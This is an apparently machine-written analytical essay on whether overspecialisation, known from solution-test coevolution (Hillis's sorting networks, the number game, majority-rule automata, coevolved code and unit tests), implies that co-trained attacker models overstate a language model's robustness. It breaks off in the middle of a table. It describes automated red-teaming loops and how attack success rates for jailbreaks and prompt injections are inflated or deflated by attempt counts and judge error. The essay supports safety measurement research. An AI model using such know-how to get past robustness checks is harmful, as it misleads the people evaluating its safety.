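# Does overspecialisation in solution-test coevolution predict that co-trained red-teamers overstate model robustness?

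## Training loops in which the tests change with what they test

Coevolution, in computer science, is a method of automated search in which the tests change along with the solutions they test. A program keeps a population of candidate solutions and a population of test cases. Solutions score by passing tests, and tests score by defeating solutions. The program then breeds new members of each population from the higher-scoring ones. Researchers have worked with the method since about 1990 and know several ways it can fail. One is overspecialisation, in which the solutions become good at the current tests but are weak against different ones.

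Developers of language models now use a similar training loop. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before someone hostile does. In automated red teaming, one model (the attacker) writes prompts meant to make another model (the target) misbehave, for instance by giving instructions for a crime. In co-training, the developer trains both models, so that each adapts to the other. If co-trained targets overspecialise as coevolved programs do, judging a target's robustness by the attacker's falling success rate would overstate it. Whether experience with the older loop is a useful guide to co-training depends on how each works.

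### Hillis's sorting networks

In the first well-known case, W. Daniel Hillis, then at the computer maker Thinking Machines, used simulated evolution to look for short sorting networks (*Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure*, 1990). A sorting network is a fixed list of steps, each of which compares the numbers in two given positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. For sixteen numbers, the shortest network known in 1962 had 65 steps, which its finders conjectured was the best possible. By 1969 the record was down to 60 steps, and it had not improved when Hillis wrote.

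Hillis began with tests that did not evolve. His population held 65,536 networks of 60 to 120 exchanges, all starting with the same 32 because most of the shortest known networks do. Each network was scored on the share of a random sample of input sequences that it sorted correctly, and only the better-scoring half of the population reproduced. After runs of up to 5,000 generations, the best network had 65 exchanges, which only matched the 1962 record. Hillis saw two causes. The population settled on a few decent designs that it could not improve without first making them worse. Also, after the first few generations, nearly every viable network sorted nearly every sequence in the sample, so the scores barely distinguished between networks.

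So he let the tests evolve as well. The networks became "hosts" and the tests "parasites", each a group of 10 to 20 input sequences. Both populations occupied the same grid. A network scored points by sorting the sequences of the parasite at its grid point, and the parasite scored a point for each sequence the network failed to sort. Whenever a flawed design spread, parasites that exposed its flaw scored well and spread after it. The population no longer got stuck, even over tens of thousands of generations, and the best network from these runs had 61 steps, one more than the smallest known network. The runs also took less computation, because a few well-aimed tests replaced many random ones.

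Hillis called the results preliminary. The figures 61 and 65 are for the best network of each kind on a single problem. Other researchers still took up the idea. Olsson (2001), in *Co-evolutionary search in asymmetric spaces*, gives the general scheme that later researchers adopted, in which a solution's score is proportional to the number of tests it solves, and a test's score to the number of solutions that fail it. Cartlidge (2004), in the doctoral thesis *Rules of Engagement*, counts Hillis's networks as the first successful use of coevolution to solve a problem, but also warns that the method can yield brittle solutions.

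Few subjects can be tested as completely as sorting networks. A network that sorts every sequence of zeros and ones will sort any sequence, so 2^16 (65,536) tests are enough to show whether a sixteen-input network works. Anyone can therefore check how well a network sorts, regardless of how it did against the parasites, but nobody has a comparable set of prompts for a language model.

### Solutions, tests and two aims

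Most coevolutionary work cannot use that check. According to the handbook chapter *Coevolutionary Principles*, these algorithms address problems where no function for evaluating a candidate exists or is known, so they select on the outcomes of encounters instead. Popovici (2017), in *Bridging Supervised Learning and Test-Based Co-optimization*, provides notation that distinguishes the outcome of an encounter from a candidate's worth. S is the set of possible solutions, T is the set of possible tests, and M(s, t) is the outcome when solution s meets test t. For sorting networks, M(s, t) is 1 if network s sorts sequence t and 0 otherwise.

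The quality of a solution, g(s), is some summary of M(s, t) over the whole of T. Somebody has to choose the summary, and two choices matter here:

- best average outcome: g(s) = the average of M(s, t) over all t in T
- best worst-case outcome: g(s) = the minimum of M(s, t) over all t in T

A perfect network gets the same score by the average as by the worst case. A network that fails on a single sequence out of 65,536 scores 0.99998 by the average and 0 by the worst case. Estimating how often ordinary use will end badly requires the average, but the worst case is the measure to use if an adversary is expected to search for the failing sequence.

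When T is large, g(s) cannot be computed on either reading, and the search must use the tests at hand. Let T_k be the tests in the loop at round k. The current score of s is the average of M(s, t) over T_k alone, while its general score is the average over all of T, or over a fair sample of it. Coevolution researchers call these subjective and objective fitness. Popovici likens a disconnect between them to overfitting in supervised learning, where a classifier does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. In supervised learning, though, the examples come from outside and stay fixed, but a coevolutionary search explores T as well as S, so it determines which tests enter the score. An unbiased estimate of g(s) needs fresh tests, and it becomes biased once anyone uses it to adjust the solution further.

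Tests also need scores. One can reward a test for being hard, as Hillis did, or for distinguishing good solutions from bad ones. These criteria differ because a test that every solution fails can't show which solutions are better.

### One round of attacker-target co-training

A loop built at Microsoft will serve as the specimen. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, first train the attacker alone, so that the target does not dominate from the start, and then train the two in alternation:

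1. The training program draws a harmful objective from a list, and the attacker writes a prompt designed to make the target fulfil it.
2. The target replies. In the version with several turns, the attacker receives the reply and writes a further prompt, up to a fixed limit.
3. A third model, the judge, grades each reply from 0 to 1 for how fully it meets the objective. Call this grade A. The exchange ends early if A passes 0.9.
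4. The program repeats the exchange several times for the same objective and compares the grades within the group.
5. During the attacker's phase the target stays frozen, and reinforcement learning makes prompts that earned a high A more likely. The attacker also earns reward for keeping to the objective and for coherence.
6. After a set number of steps the roles change. The attacker stays frozen and the target earns 1 − A. Harmless requests are part of the same batches, and on those the target earns reward for being helpful, since otherwise it could win by refusing everything.

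*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) uses a different loop, in which a single model alternates between attacker and target.

Popovici's notation fits this loop with one adjustment. The solution s is the target with its present weights, a test t is an attack, and M(s, t) is 1 − A. The attacker, however, is a generator of tests rather than a stored set of them like Hillis's parasites. It produces some attacks often, others rarely and most never, and training changes those frequencies. T_k is therefore the distribution of attacks that the attacker produces in round k, and the target's current score is its average result over that distribution. Like the parasites, the attacker is rewarded for difficulty.

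A problem like the one Hillis had with uninformative tests also occurs here. Bullwinkel and colleagues compute the learning signal from differences within each group of attempts at an objective, so neither model learns from a group in which every attempt gets the same grade.

### What an attack success rate measures

The usual summary of such a contest is the attack success rate. Bullwinkel and colleagues define it as the percentage of goals for which the target gives a response that a separate classifier labels harmful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) objects to the name because the figure normally counts the goals that attackers reach, not the attacks that work. Depending on the study, a goal may count as reached if one attempt in several hundred succeeds.

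If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K, so a 1% chance per attempt becomes 98% in 392 attempts. The number 392 comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticised. The comparison reported success rates of 89% for one attack method and 31% for another, but the first had 392 responses per prompt to choose from and the second had one. Chouldechova and colleagues also tested Llama 2 7B Chat without any attack method. They gave the model 160 unaltered prompts, 50 times each at a high randomness setting, and found that it complied at least once for 83% of them. The original study of those prompts, which used a different judge, had reported 31% for a single response and 88% for its strongest attack.

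Commercial models show the same sensitivity. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. The attacks were prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that the model reads while working. In one graphical environment without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. If each attempt in the graphical environment had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed. The observed rate was lower, so the independence in the formula cannot be taken for granted. Attacks probably succeed right away in some scenarios and hardly ever in others.

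The judge adds an error of its own. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failed attacks that it mistakes for successes. For single attempts the expected reported rate is then

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that both truly fail half the time, and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The reported failure rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge overcounts failures on one system and undercounts them on the other. When the target is very robust, false alarms can outnumber the attacks that really succeed. If the true success rate is 1%, a judge that detects every successful attack but also flags 5% of failed ones will report a rate of about 6%.

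Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, compared four automated judges with 6,642 human labels on the outputs of attacked models and found that the judges were, on average, only slightly better than chance. Their sample contains only outputs that another automated judge had flagged as harmful. It leaves out plain refusals, which any judge gets right, so accuracy over all outputs is presumably much higher. But the flagged outputs are the ones that count towards an attack's success rate. The judges' false positives especially inflated the measured success rate of Best-of-N, an attack that samples a great many responses.

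A robustness figure, such as an attack success rate of 4%, therefore means very little without the attacker, the number of attempts and the judge used to measure it. The number of attempts also determines which of Popovici's two aims the figure approximates. With one attempt per goal, it reflects an average over the attacks that this attacker tends to write. With more attempts, it moves towards a worst case, but only among the attacks that this attacker is at all likely to write.

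### The argument from coevolution to red teaming

The inference from evolved programs to co-trained language models has four premises:

1. Solutions trained on coevolving tests can fit those tests at the expense of others.
2. When they do, their current score exceeds their general score.
3. Attacker-target co-training works the same way as solution-test coevolution.
4. The robustness figure that people rely on comes from the co-trained attacker.

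Therefore, that figure overstates the target's robustness.

Premises 1 and 2 are about coevolution in general. Premise 3 applies them to language models, and "the same way" must mean the same in whatever respects produce the overspecialisation, not just in outline. Premise 4 is about how developers use their numbers. In *GPT-Red*, for instance, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's attacker of that name both to train the model GPT-5.6 and to measure its robustness, though they also tested the model on attacks written by people.

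The robustness gap is the success rate of a reference set of attacks minus that of the co-trained attacker, measured on the same target with the same number of attempts and the same judge. The reference set is chosen to represent what the target may face beyond its training partner. If the argument is right, the gap is positive.

The strength of this prediction depends on the word "can" in premise 1. Strictly, the premises show only that if a target has fitted its attacker at the expense of its defences against other attacks, the figure from that attacker overstates the target's robustness. To conclude that co-trained red-teamers generally overstate robustness, we would also need to know how often such fitting happens and how much it inflates the figure.

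## Overspecialisation and the other ways coevolution fails

Coevolution can fail in at least five ways, and several look identical on a chart of scores. We therefore need a definition that separates overspecialisation from similar failures to measure how often evolved programs fit their tests at the expense of other tests.

### Refinement that brings weakness

A solution overspecialises when it is refined against its current opponents or tests in a way that makes it weak against different ones. Miconi and Channon, in *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm*, describe such a solution as "overly refined with regard to its current competitive environment" and say it then loses its place to a trivial rival that presents a quite different problem. They pair this with opportunism, in which a crude strategy spreads by exploiting one particular weakness of more sophisticated opponents. Often both happen at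 once, when an opportunist beats an overspecialised solution. Miconi and Channon apply to both a phrase from the computer scientists Richard Watson and Jordan Pollack, "focusing on the wrong thing".

Cartlidge gives the example of tennis players who evolve against opponents with slow reactions. Hitting the ball harder wins points, so power increases over generations at the expense of agility, accuracy and stamina. The resulting players would struggle against an all-rounder. Cartlidge also calls overspecialisation subjective, because it depends on what someone wants the solutions for. A lizard species has no assigned task, so a biologist has no grounds for calling it overspecialised unless it dies out. Calling a solution overspecialised therefore requires a stated set of tests that it ought to pass, much as measuring the robustness gap requires a reference set of attacks.

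### A number game

Watson and Pollack also devised a toy model, the number game, in which each solution and each test is just a short list of numbers. In *Learning the Ideal Evaluation Function*, de Jong and Pollack use a version that makes overspecialisation likely. Only the position of the test's largest number counts, and a solution passes if its own number in that position is at least as large. With two numbers each, the rule works out like this for four tests and two solutions:

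| Test | What a solution needs | Solution (9, 2) | Solution (6, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 1) | first number at least 7 | passes | fails |
| (8, 3) | first number at least 8 | passes | fails |
| (1, 5) | second number at least 5 | fails | passes |
| (2, 4) | second number at least 4 | fails | passes |

If the loop contains only (7, 1) and (8, 3), then (9, 2) has a current score of 100% and (6, 6) has 0%, so selection keeps (9, 2) and discards (6, 6).

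To get a general score, suppose a test is equally likely to be any pair of numbers between 0 and 10. If the test's first number is larger, a solution (a, b) passes when that number is at most a. On a graph, the tests it passes this way fill a triangle of area a²/2. The tests it passes on the second number fill a triangle of area b²/2. All possible tests fill a square of area 100, so the general score is (a² + b²)/200. The solution (9, 2) has a general score of 42.5%, less than half its current score.

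The all-rounder (6, 6) has a general score of only 36%, so the specialist (9, 2) is better on average. But the specialist is also much easier to attack. A test as weak as (0, 3) defeats it, whereas a test needs a number above 6 to defeat (6, 6). De Jong and Pollack judge solutions by their smallest number, which is 2 for the specialist and 6 for the all-rounder. So whether overspecialisation has made a solution worse can depend on whether we judge it by its average result or its weakest point. By either measure, a current score of 100% overstates how good (9, 2) is.

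A gap between the two scores can also appear without overspecialisation, when the tests in the loop are easy. If the loop had contained only (1, 5) and (2, 4), the all-rounder would also have had a current score of 100%, while its general score stayed at 36%, even though it has not specialised in anything.

De Jong and Pollack ran the game with five numbers and made general progress difficult. Most mutations that raised one number (86%) lowered another, usually by more, so a number that no current test measured would tend to fall. They compared several selection methods, averaging each over 100 runs. All of the methods rewarded tests for distinguishing between solutions, but solutions kept improving on all five numbers only under the strictest rule for replacing tests. That rule let a new test replace only its own parent, and only if it made every distinction the parent made and at least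 one more. Under the looser rules, solutions failed to keep improving on at least one number, and their smallest number declined.

In an easier game, with two numbers that both counted in every test, all the methods made at least some progress. So coevolution does not always cause overspecialisation. In the five-number game, overspecialisation depended on whether the tests kept covering every ability that mattered.

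### Disengagement, cycling, forgetting and mediocre stable states

Disengagement happens when one side wins every contest. All the losers then have the same score, as do all the winners, so selection can't favour any individual over others on its side, and both populations drift at random. Cartlidge explains why rewarding tests for difficulty makes this worse. When tests win nearly all the time, the few that some solutions can pass are the only ones that still distinguish between solutions. But those tests have the lowest scores in their population, so they leave the fewest offspring and soon disappear. Disengagement is more likely when one side has an easier task, as in simulated pursuit, where evading is often much easier than catching, at least at first.

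Miconi and Channon met a severe case when they evolved simulated creatures that competed to grab a box. Once one population had a halfway effective method, all its members beat all their opponents. They fixed this by comparing two members of the same population on how well each did against a common opponent. Even if both lost, one usually lost by less, so selection could favour it. This works only if scores show the margin of a win or loss. In contests that record only a winner and a loser, such as the number game, a lopsided match doesn't show which of two losers did better. Co-trained language models can also get stuck when every attempt earns the same grade.

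Cycling requires strategies that beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Nolfi and Floreano, in *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, describe a four-step cycle. Suppose predators with strategy A1 catch prey with strategy B1. The prey switch to B2, which escapes A1, and the predators respond with A2, which catches B2. But B1 escapes A2, so the prey return to B1, and the predators then return to A1. Each change is an improvement against the current opponents, yet after four changes both populations are back where they began.

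Nolfi and Floreano observed such cycles in simulations of small wheeled robots. The predator had a camera, while the prey could drive twice as fast. Each population had 100 members and evolved for 100 generations, and each robot's score came from contests with the best opponents of the ten previous generations. Nolfi and Floreano then matched the best robot of every generation against the best opponent of every generation. Averaged over ten runs, performance did not rise. Even in the most successful run, it improved for a while and then dropped suddenly. In all the runs, the predators kept losing and rediscovering the same two classes of strategy, even though they had been tested against ten generations of past champions.

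Forgetting is the loss of an ability that no current test requires. Cartlidge treats it as a direct result of scoring individuals only against their contemporaries. Forgetting makes cycles possible, because B1 can work a second time only if the predators have by then lost their answer to it. It can also happen without a cycle, if the old opponents never return. Forgetting differs from overspecialisation in that it affects only tests the population once passed, whereas an overspecialised solution may be weak against tests the search has never produced. When (9, 2) takes over from (6, 6), the population overspecialises, and it has also forgotten something if tests like (1, 5) were ever in the loop.

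In a mediocre stable state, both sides settle at a poor level because neither gains by leaving it. Cartlidge imagines two populations of chess players who take turns with the white pieces. If every player deliberately loses when playing black, everyone wins half their games without playing well. In his other example, one population generates coin tosses and another predicts them. Ideally the tosses are random and each predictor guesses heads half the time. But if half the predictors always say heads and the other half always say tails, the population also wins 50% of the time, even though each predictor would lose every time to a generator that always produced the opposite side. Cartlidge knew of no technique designed specifically for this problem.

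### One falling failure rate, several causes

You can't reliably tell these cases apart from the solutions' failure rate on the current tests alone. The four histories below, from the number game, all start with a solution at (6, 6) that fails both tests in the loop, (7, 1) and (8, 3).

| What happens | Solution at the end | Tests at the end | Failure rate on current tests | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
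| General improvement | (9, 6) | (7, 1), (8, 3) | 100% to 0% | 36% to 58.5% |
| Overspecialisation | (8, 1) | (7, 1), (8, 3) | 100% to 0% | 36% to 32.5% |
| Tests move to another phase of a cycle | (6, 6) | (1, 5), (2, 4) | 100% to 0% | 36%, unchanged |
| Disengagement, after which the tests drift | (6, 6) | (3, 1), (4, 2) | 100% to 0% | 36%, unchanged |

In the last case, every solution fails at first, so all tests score equally and can become easy by chance. Disengagement can also happen when the solutions win every contest. Their failure rate then falls to zero and stays there however much they later deteriorate, as long as the tests deteriorate too. In a mediocre stable state, the failure rate levels off. If a chess population began by losing most of its games, its failure rate would fall to 50% and stay there. We would expect the same pattern from a population that had caught up with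 a strong rival.

A longer record of the rate can reveal some of these failures. A rate that later climbs again indicates cycling, and one that stays at exactly zero or 100% suggests disengagement. A longer record doesn't reveal overspecialisation, because its symptoms appear only on tests outside the loop.

Cartlidge describes the general problem as one of measurement. Scores in ordinary evolution measure the same quantity in every generation, but in coevolution the score in generation 50 comes from different opponents than the score in generation 1, so the two are not comparable. A rising score can mean that one population has improved at the other's expense, or that both have become worse at different rates.

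Richter (2018), in *Codynamic Fitness Landscapes of Coevolutionary Minimal Substrates*, explains that cycling, overspecialisation and disengagement all occur because a gain in the current score may not be a gain in the general score. Jaśkowski and Krawiec, in *Coordinate System Archive for Coevolution*, partly blame the practice of adding many outcomes into one number. On the four tests in the first table, (9, 2) and (6, 6) both score 50%, though each passes the two tests that the other fails. Some researchers therefore treat each test as a separate objective and discard a solution only if another does at least as well on every test and better on at least one. This protects rare abilities but often leaves too many survivors, in some experiments over 75% of all the individuals that the search had explored.

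### Local, historical and global progress

"Progress" can mean three things in coevolution, and Miconi (2007), in *The Road to Everywhere*, holds that much of the confusion in the field came from mixing them up. Take a new solution and its ancestor, and compare their results against the same opponents:

- Local progress: the new solution does better against the current opponents.
- Historical progress: it does better against all the opponents that the search has met so far.
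- Global progress: it does better against all possible opponents.

In Popovici's notation, the three sets of opponents are T_k, everything in T_1 to T_k together, and T.

Selection directly produces only local progress. An archive can add historical progress by keeping old opponents, so that selection also rewards doing well against them. No mechanism can enforce global progress in the same way, since that would require opponents that nobody has found yet. Miconi finds two doubtful assumptions in the early research: that local progress adds up to historical progress, and that historical progress amounts to global progress.

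The cycling robots contradict the first assumption, and the number game shows the problem with the second. Suppose every test so far has had its larger number first, and that number has never exceeded 8. A solution that moves from (6, 6) to (8, 1) then passes every test in the run so far, including some that its ancestor failed. This is local and historical progress, but the solution's general score has dropped from 36% to 32.5%.

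Keeping every test would not remove the difficulty. Miconi reports a proof by the computer scientist Sevan Ficici that, when the aim is the best average score, perfect historical progress can still lead away from the best solution. The leading solution can also change repeatedly as tests accumulate. After tests (7, 1) and (8, 3), the specialist (9, 2) leads the all-rounder (6, 6) by two passes to none. Adding (1, 5), (2, 4) and (3, 5) puts the all-rounder ahead by three to two. Two more tests like the first pair put the specialist ahead again, by four to three.

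Ficici found that this back-and-forth cannot happen if the search aims for a Nash equilibrium, here a mixture of strategies such that no strategy does better against it than it does against itself. Once new evidence displaces such a champion, no later evidence can reinstate it. But this guarantee holds only if the search keeps every opponent and continues to compare new and old individuals against all of them, which may soon take too much computation.

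### The hall of fame

Rosin and Belew's hall of fame is one of the oldest and simplest archives. After each generation, the program stores the champion of each population. Later individuals compete against a random selection of stored champions as well as current opponents. This is meant to prevent cycling, since a population that abandons its answer to an old strategy now loses score.

Nolfi and Floreano tried this on their robots, and it reduced the tendency to cycle. In a further experiment, however, robots that evolved without a hall of fame tended to beat robots that evolved with one. Miconi and Channon point out that this happened even though the robots with a hall of fame were better at beating their own ancestors.

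This is probably because the archive keeps growing while each generation adds only one new champion. After 100 generations, a random draw from the archive picks the latest champion 1% of the time. Nolfi and Floreano observed that the pressure to cope with current opponents fades as the pressure to cope with past ones increases. Miconi and Channon call this ossification, in which selection adapts individuals to the particular history of one run. Cartlidge adds that coevolution with a large hall of fame approaches ordinary evolution against a fixed set of tests. The search can then get stuck on merely decent designs again, one of the problems that led Hillis to let his tests evolve.

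The finding is limited to simple robot controllers in one kind of contest, and the archive did not do worse in every setting. Matches between two groups of robots also do not measure global progress, because each group is only a small sample of possible opponents. But one case in which a better record against ancestors went with a worse record against unfamiliar opponents is enough to refute the assumption that historical progress amounts to global progress.

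More recent results are more favourable to archives. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (Nolfi and Pagliuca, 2025) compared four methods on predator and prey robots, including a hall of fame with random draws, in runs of 75 billion evaluation steps each. All four produced global progress in the long term, though they differed in how fast they progressed and how often they slipped back. Nolfi and Pagliuca consider it reasonable to expect some generalisation from an archive, though not guaranteed, because having to beat more and more old opponents favours strategies that work widely.

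The best of the four, the Generalist method, used no archive. It trained robots against some of the available opponents and tested them against the rest, so it could discard changes that helped only against the training opponents. A hall of fame has no such check, because every opponent in it may also be used for training.

Beating every past opponent therefore does not establish that a solution is good in general. It is evidence against forgetting and cycling, at least for the strategies in the archive. But the archive contains only opponents that one search produced in response to its own earlier solutions, so it is not a random sample of possible opponents, and a larger archive from the same search may only repeat the same few challenges. The solution (9, 2) would pass a million tests whose larger number comes first and is no more than 9, and it would still fail (0, 3). Likewise, a language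 model that withstands every earlier version of its attacker has made historical progress, but it may still fail against an attacker with a different history. To estimate global progress, Nolfi and Pagliuca test their robots against opponents that evolved in independent runs.

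## What happens when programs and their tests evolve together

The number game shows that a solution can fit its tests at the expense of other tests, but it is a toy built to make that likely. Testing the idea in a real search requires a problem in which the tests evolve and general performance can be measured separately. Pagie and Mitchell's *A comparison of evolutionary and coevolutionary search* studies such a problem. Its results give some support to premise 1, that such fitting happens in coevolution, but count against premise 2, that the current score then exceeds the general score.

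### Automata that find the majority

The solutions were cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, that all update together by one fixed rule. Here a cell's next state depended on its own state and those of three neighbours on each side, so a rule was a table with 2^7 = 128 entries. The 149 cells were joined in a ring. A test was a string of 149 bits that set the starting states. Within 320 steps, the automaton had to turn every cell to whichever value was more common in the string. This is hard because each cell's update uses the states of only seven cells, and no automaton of this kind gets every string of every length right.

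Searches on this problem find three kinds of strategy:

- Default automata always give the same answer, so they are right about half the time.
- Block-expanding automata give one answer unless the string contains a long run of the other bit, usually at least seven in a row. The run then spreads around the ring. Long runs of 1s are more common in strings with many 1s, so these automata are right 55% to 72% of the time.
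- Particle automata combine information from distant parts of the ring through moving patterns that interact. They are right at least 72% of the time, and the best one known at the time reached 86%.

These percentages are general scores, measured on a large sample of strings in which each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The share of 1s in such a string, called its density, is nearly always close to one half, which makes the majority hard to find.

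Pagie and Mitchell placed 900 automata and 900 strings on a grid. Each automaton's current score came from the nine strings at and around its own grid point. They ran three versions of the search 100 times each, for 5,000 generations per run, and changed only the source of the strings:

| Source of the strings | Runs that found a particle automaton | Average general score of the best particle automata |
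|---|---|---|
| Random strings, new in every generation | 2 | not given |
| Whole strings evolve | 86 | 0.76 |
| Only densities evolve, and the bits are random | 23 | 0.80 |

In the second version, a string scored only if the automaton at its grid point misclassified it, and the formula gave higher scores to easier strings. This kept the strings from becoming impossibly hard. Earlier coevolutionary searches on this problem had often cycled, with strings alternating between mostly 0s and mostly 1s while the automata switched from one default answer to the other.

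The evolved strings helped because they were misleading. If a string is mostly 0s but has one long block of 1s, a block-expanding automaton spreads the block around the ring and gets the answer wrong. Pagie and Mitchell call such blocks deceptive, and counted one only if it had less than a 1% chance of appearing in a random string of the same density. In the evolutionary run they examined, deceptive blocks became common while block-expanding automata were the best in the population. Block-expanding automata then scored lower, which gave particle automata an advantage. When only densities evolved, a string could not pass a deceptive block on to its offspring, and the number of successful evolutionary runs fell from 86 to 23.

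Random strings did so badly because many were too easy, a problem similar to the one in Hillis's first attempt. Every density from 0 to 1 was equally likely, so many strings had far more of one digit than the other, and a block-expanding automaton could classify them easily. Such automata had fairly high current scores and much lower general scores. The clearest inflation of scores in this experiment therefore came from tests that did not evolve.

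### Less general automata with understated scores

The lower average of 0.76 is the evidence for premise 1. Pagie and Mitchell suggest that strings evolved to exploit particular weaknesses are less typical than random strings of a given density, so automata that adapt to the evolved strings become less general. They say only that this "may explain" the difference.

The averages cover only successful runs, which is one reason to treat them with caution. If the 86 scores in the second version were roughly normally distributed, with their reported standard deviation of 0.04, the best 23 would average about 0.81. Evolving whole strings may therefore have produced just as many very good automata, along with many weaker ones that the other method never reached. When whole strings evolved, all the cruder strategies also survived alongside the best one, and strong automata spread less widely, which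 could also have held back their refinement.

Premise 2 has less support. In a single run, Pagie and Mitchell compared the automata's accuracy on the current evolved strings with their accuracy on random strings of the same densities. From the appearance of block-expanding automata until the end of the run, accuracy was lower on the evolved strings, so the current score understated how well the automata handled ordinary strings of those densities.

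Automata that adapt to the current strings score higher on them, but selection also favours strings that defeat these particular automata, which lowers the score. In this run the second effect was larger. The relative size of these two effects also determines whether an attacker's success rate overstates or understates a target's robustness.

Because the comparison holds density fixed, it shows that the evolved patterns made strings harder than usual for their density. It does not show that the current score was below the general score of about 0.76, since the general score uses strings with densities close to one half and the evolved strings may have had easier densities.

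Pagie and Mitchell also tested five good particle automata from the last generation on strings from the whole run. On strings from the block-expanding period, these automata did better than on random strings of equal density, so the patterns that misled block-expanding automata helped them. On strings from the particle period, they did worse than on random strings, and the gap was wider than it had been for the automata of that time. The final automata were evidently still vulnerable to the strings that earlier particle automata had faced. The wider gap is harder to interpret, because the average for the earlier automata includes crude ones that give the same answer whatever the pattern.

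### Programs evolved from a specification

Testing an ordinary program requires some way to determine the right output, whereas a string of bits can be scored by counting its 1s. Arcuri and Yao (2014), in *Co-evolutionary automatic programming for software development*, used a formal specification, which states in logic the conditions a correct output must meet. For sorting, the output must contain the same items as the input, in sorted order. Programs and tests scored points against each other, much as in Hillis's scheme. The method succeeded on seven small problems, including sorting, finding a median and classifying triangles.

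Arcuri (2009), in *Automatic Software Generation and Improvement Through Search Based Techniques*, used the triangle problem to illustrate how a simple, incorrect program can pass every test in a training set. For instance, a program might call a triangle isosceles only if its first two sides are equal, so it would pass a test with sides (4, 4, 3) but fail one with sides (3, 4, 4). If all the isosceles triangles in the loop are of the first kind, the program has a perfect current score. The search can find the second kind because a specification can be used to check the program's output on any input. But the specification guarantees only that each test is correct, not that the tests cover every way a program can go wrong. Success at the end also doesn't show how the programs' current and general scores compared during the search.

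Arcuri applied the same framework to repairing faulty programs. In that field, a patch is plausible if it passes the available tests and correct if it also does what the developer intended (*ComPass*, 2026). A plausible but incorrect patch is called an overfitting patch. *ComPass* cites a 2015 study by Qi and colleagues in which most plausible patches were incorrect. According to *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques* (2026), later results confirmed that most generated patches overfit, whatever the repair method.

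The finding is disputed. *Exploring Generalizable Automated Program Repair with Large Language Models* (2025) cites a more recent analysis that found overfitting less of a problem than researchers had assumed, but *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) found that patches from language models often overfit and that developer-written tests could fail to catch them.

The tests in this research usually stay fixed, and a plausible patch is by definition one that passes them all. Its current score is 100%, so any error in that score must be an overstatement. The automata's scores could err in either direction because the strings kept changing to defeat them. An overfitting patch also isn't always overspecialised. It fits the definition of overspecialisation if it breaks something that used to work, but not if it only leaves part of the bug unfixed.

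### Four systems built on language models

Language models can write both programs and tests, and several groups have made the two adapt to each other. The tests here are unit tests, each of which gives an input and the output that the program should return. Three of the systems train language models by reinforcement learning:

- CURE, from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*
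- UTRL, from Lee, Hwang and Lee (2025), in *Learning to Generate Unit test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*
- Code-A1, from Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*

The fourth, *CoCoEvo* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025), leaves the model unchanged and evolves a population of programs and tests for each problem.

To show overspecialisation, a study would need to score the same programs on both the generated tests and independent ones, and find some sign that improving on the generated tests made the programs worse on the independent ones. None of the four studies compares the two scores.

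| System | Who writes the tests | What guarantees that a test is correct | Are programs' scores on generated tests reported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | The model that also writes the programs | Trusted tests identify correct programs, which then serve to check the generated tests | No, and the programs are not trained on them |
| UTRL | A second model | A trusted solution must pass the test | Indirectly, as the share of programs that the tests catch |
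| Code-A1 | A second model, which sees the program | A trusted solution supplies the right output | Only as curves for the training problems |
| CoCoEvo | The model that also writes the programs | Nothing | No |

CURE cannot show overspecialisation because it rewards code only for passing the trusted tests that come with each training problem. It rewards a generated test for passing every correct program and failing incorrect ones. Training therefore adapts the tests to the programs but doesn't reward programs for fitting the generated tests.

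Wang and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter version became more accurate on all five held-out benchmarks, including a rise from 31.1% to 37.1% on LiveBench and from 5.4% to 8.2% on CodeForces. They also froze a trained tester and used its tests as the only reward for training a different model, which improved about as much as one trained on trusted tests. So a program writer can learn from generated tests without an obvious loss of generality, at least when the tester has stopped changing.

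Wang and colleagues also analyse how well generated tests rank programs. Let p be the share of generated tests that are correct, a the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and b the chance that a wrong program passes an incorrect one. They assume that a correct program passes every correct test and fails every incorrect one. On a single test, a correct program then beats a wrong one with probability p(1 − a) and loses to it with probability (1 − p)b. If outcomes on different tests are independent, enough tests will rank the correct program higher whenever

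p(1 − a) − (1 − p)b > 0.

After training with CURE's reward, a was 36.5% and b was 9.1%, so the condition holds as long as more than about an eighth of the tests are correct. But a wrong program still passes more than a third of the correct tests. Generated tests can therefore be good enough to rank programs even when the pass rate is a poor measure of how good a program is.

### A high pass rate with little loss of generality

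UTRL trains two copies of the model Qwen3-4B in turn, one to write programs and the other to write tests. A test counts as valid only if a trusted solution passes it. The tester earns reward for writing valid tests and for catching faulty programs, and the coder earns reward for passing the tester's valid tests.

On 945 held-out problems, the coder trained on coevolving tests wrote a correct program on its first attempt 15.3% of the time, compared with 15.9% for a copy trained on trusted tests. This small gap suggests that fitting the coevolving tests did not badly damage the coder's general ability. Training on tests from GPT-4o, which did not adapt to the coder, left accuracy under 12%.

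The scores on the generated tests look very different. Lee and colleagues report how many of the coder's programs failed at least one valid generated test, averaged over the evaluation problems. The share was 62.6% before they updated the coder and 37.5% afterwards, with the tester unchanged. Subtracting these from 100% gives the share of programs that passed, which can then stand beside the share that passed the trusted tests:

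| Programs that pass | Before the coder's update | After it |
|---|---|---|
| All valid generated tests | 37.4% | 62.5% |
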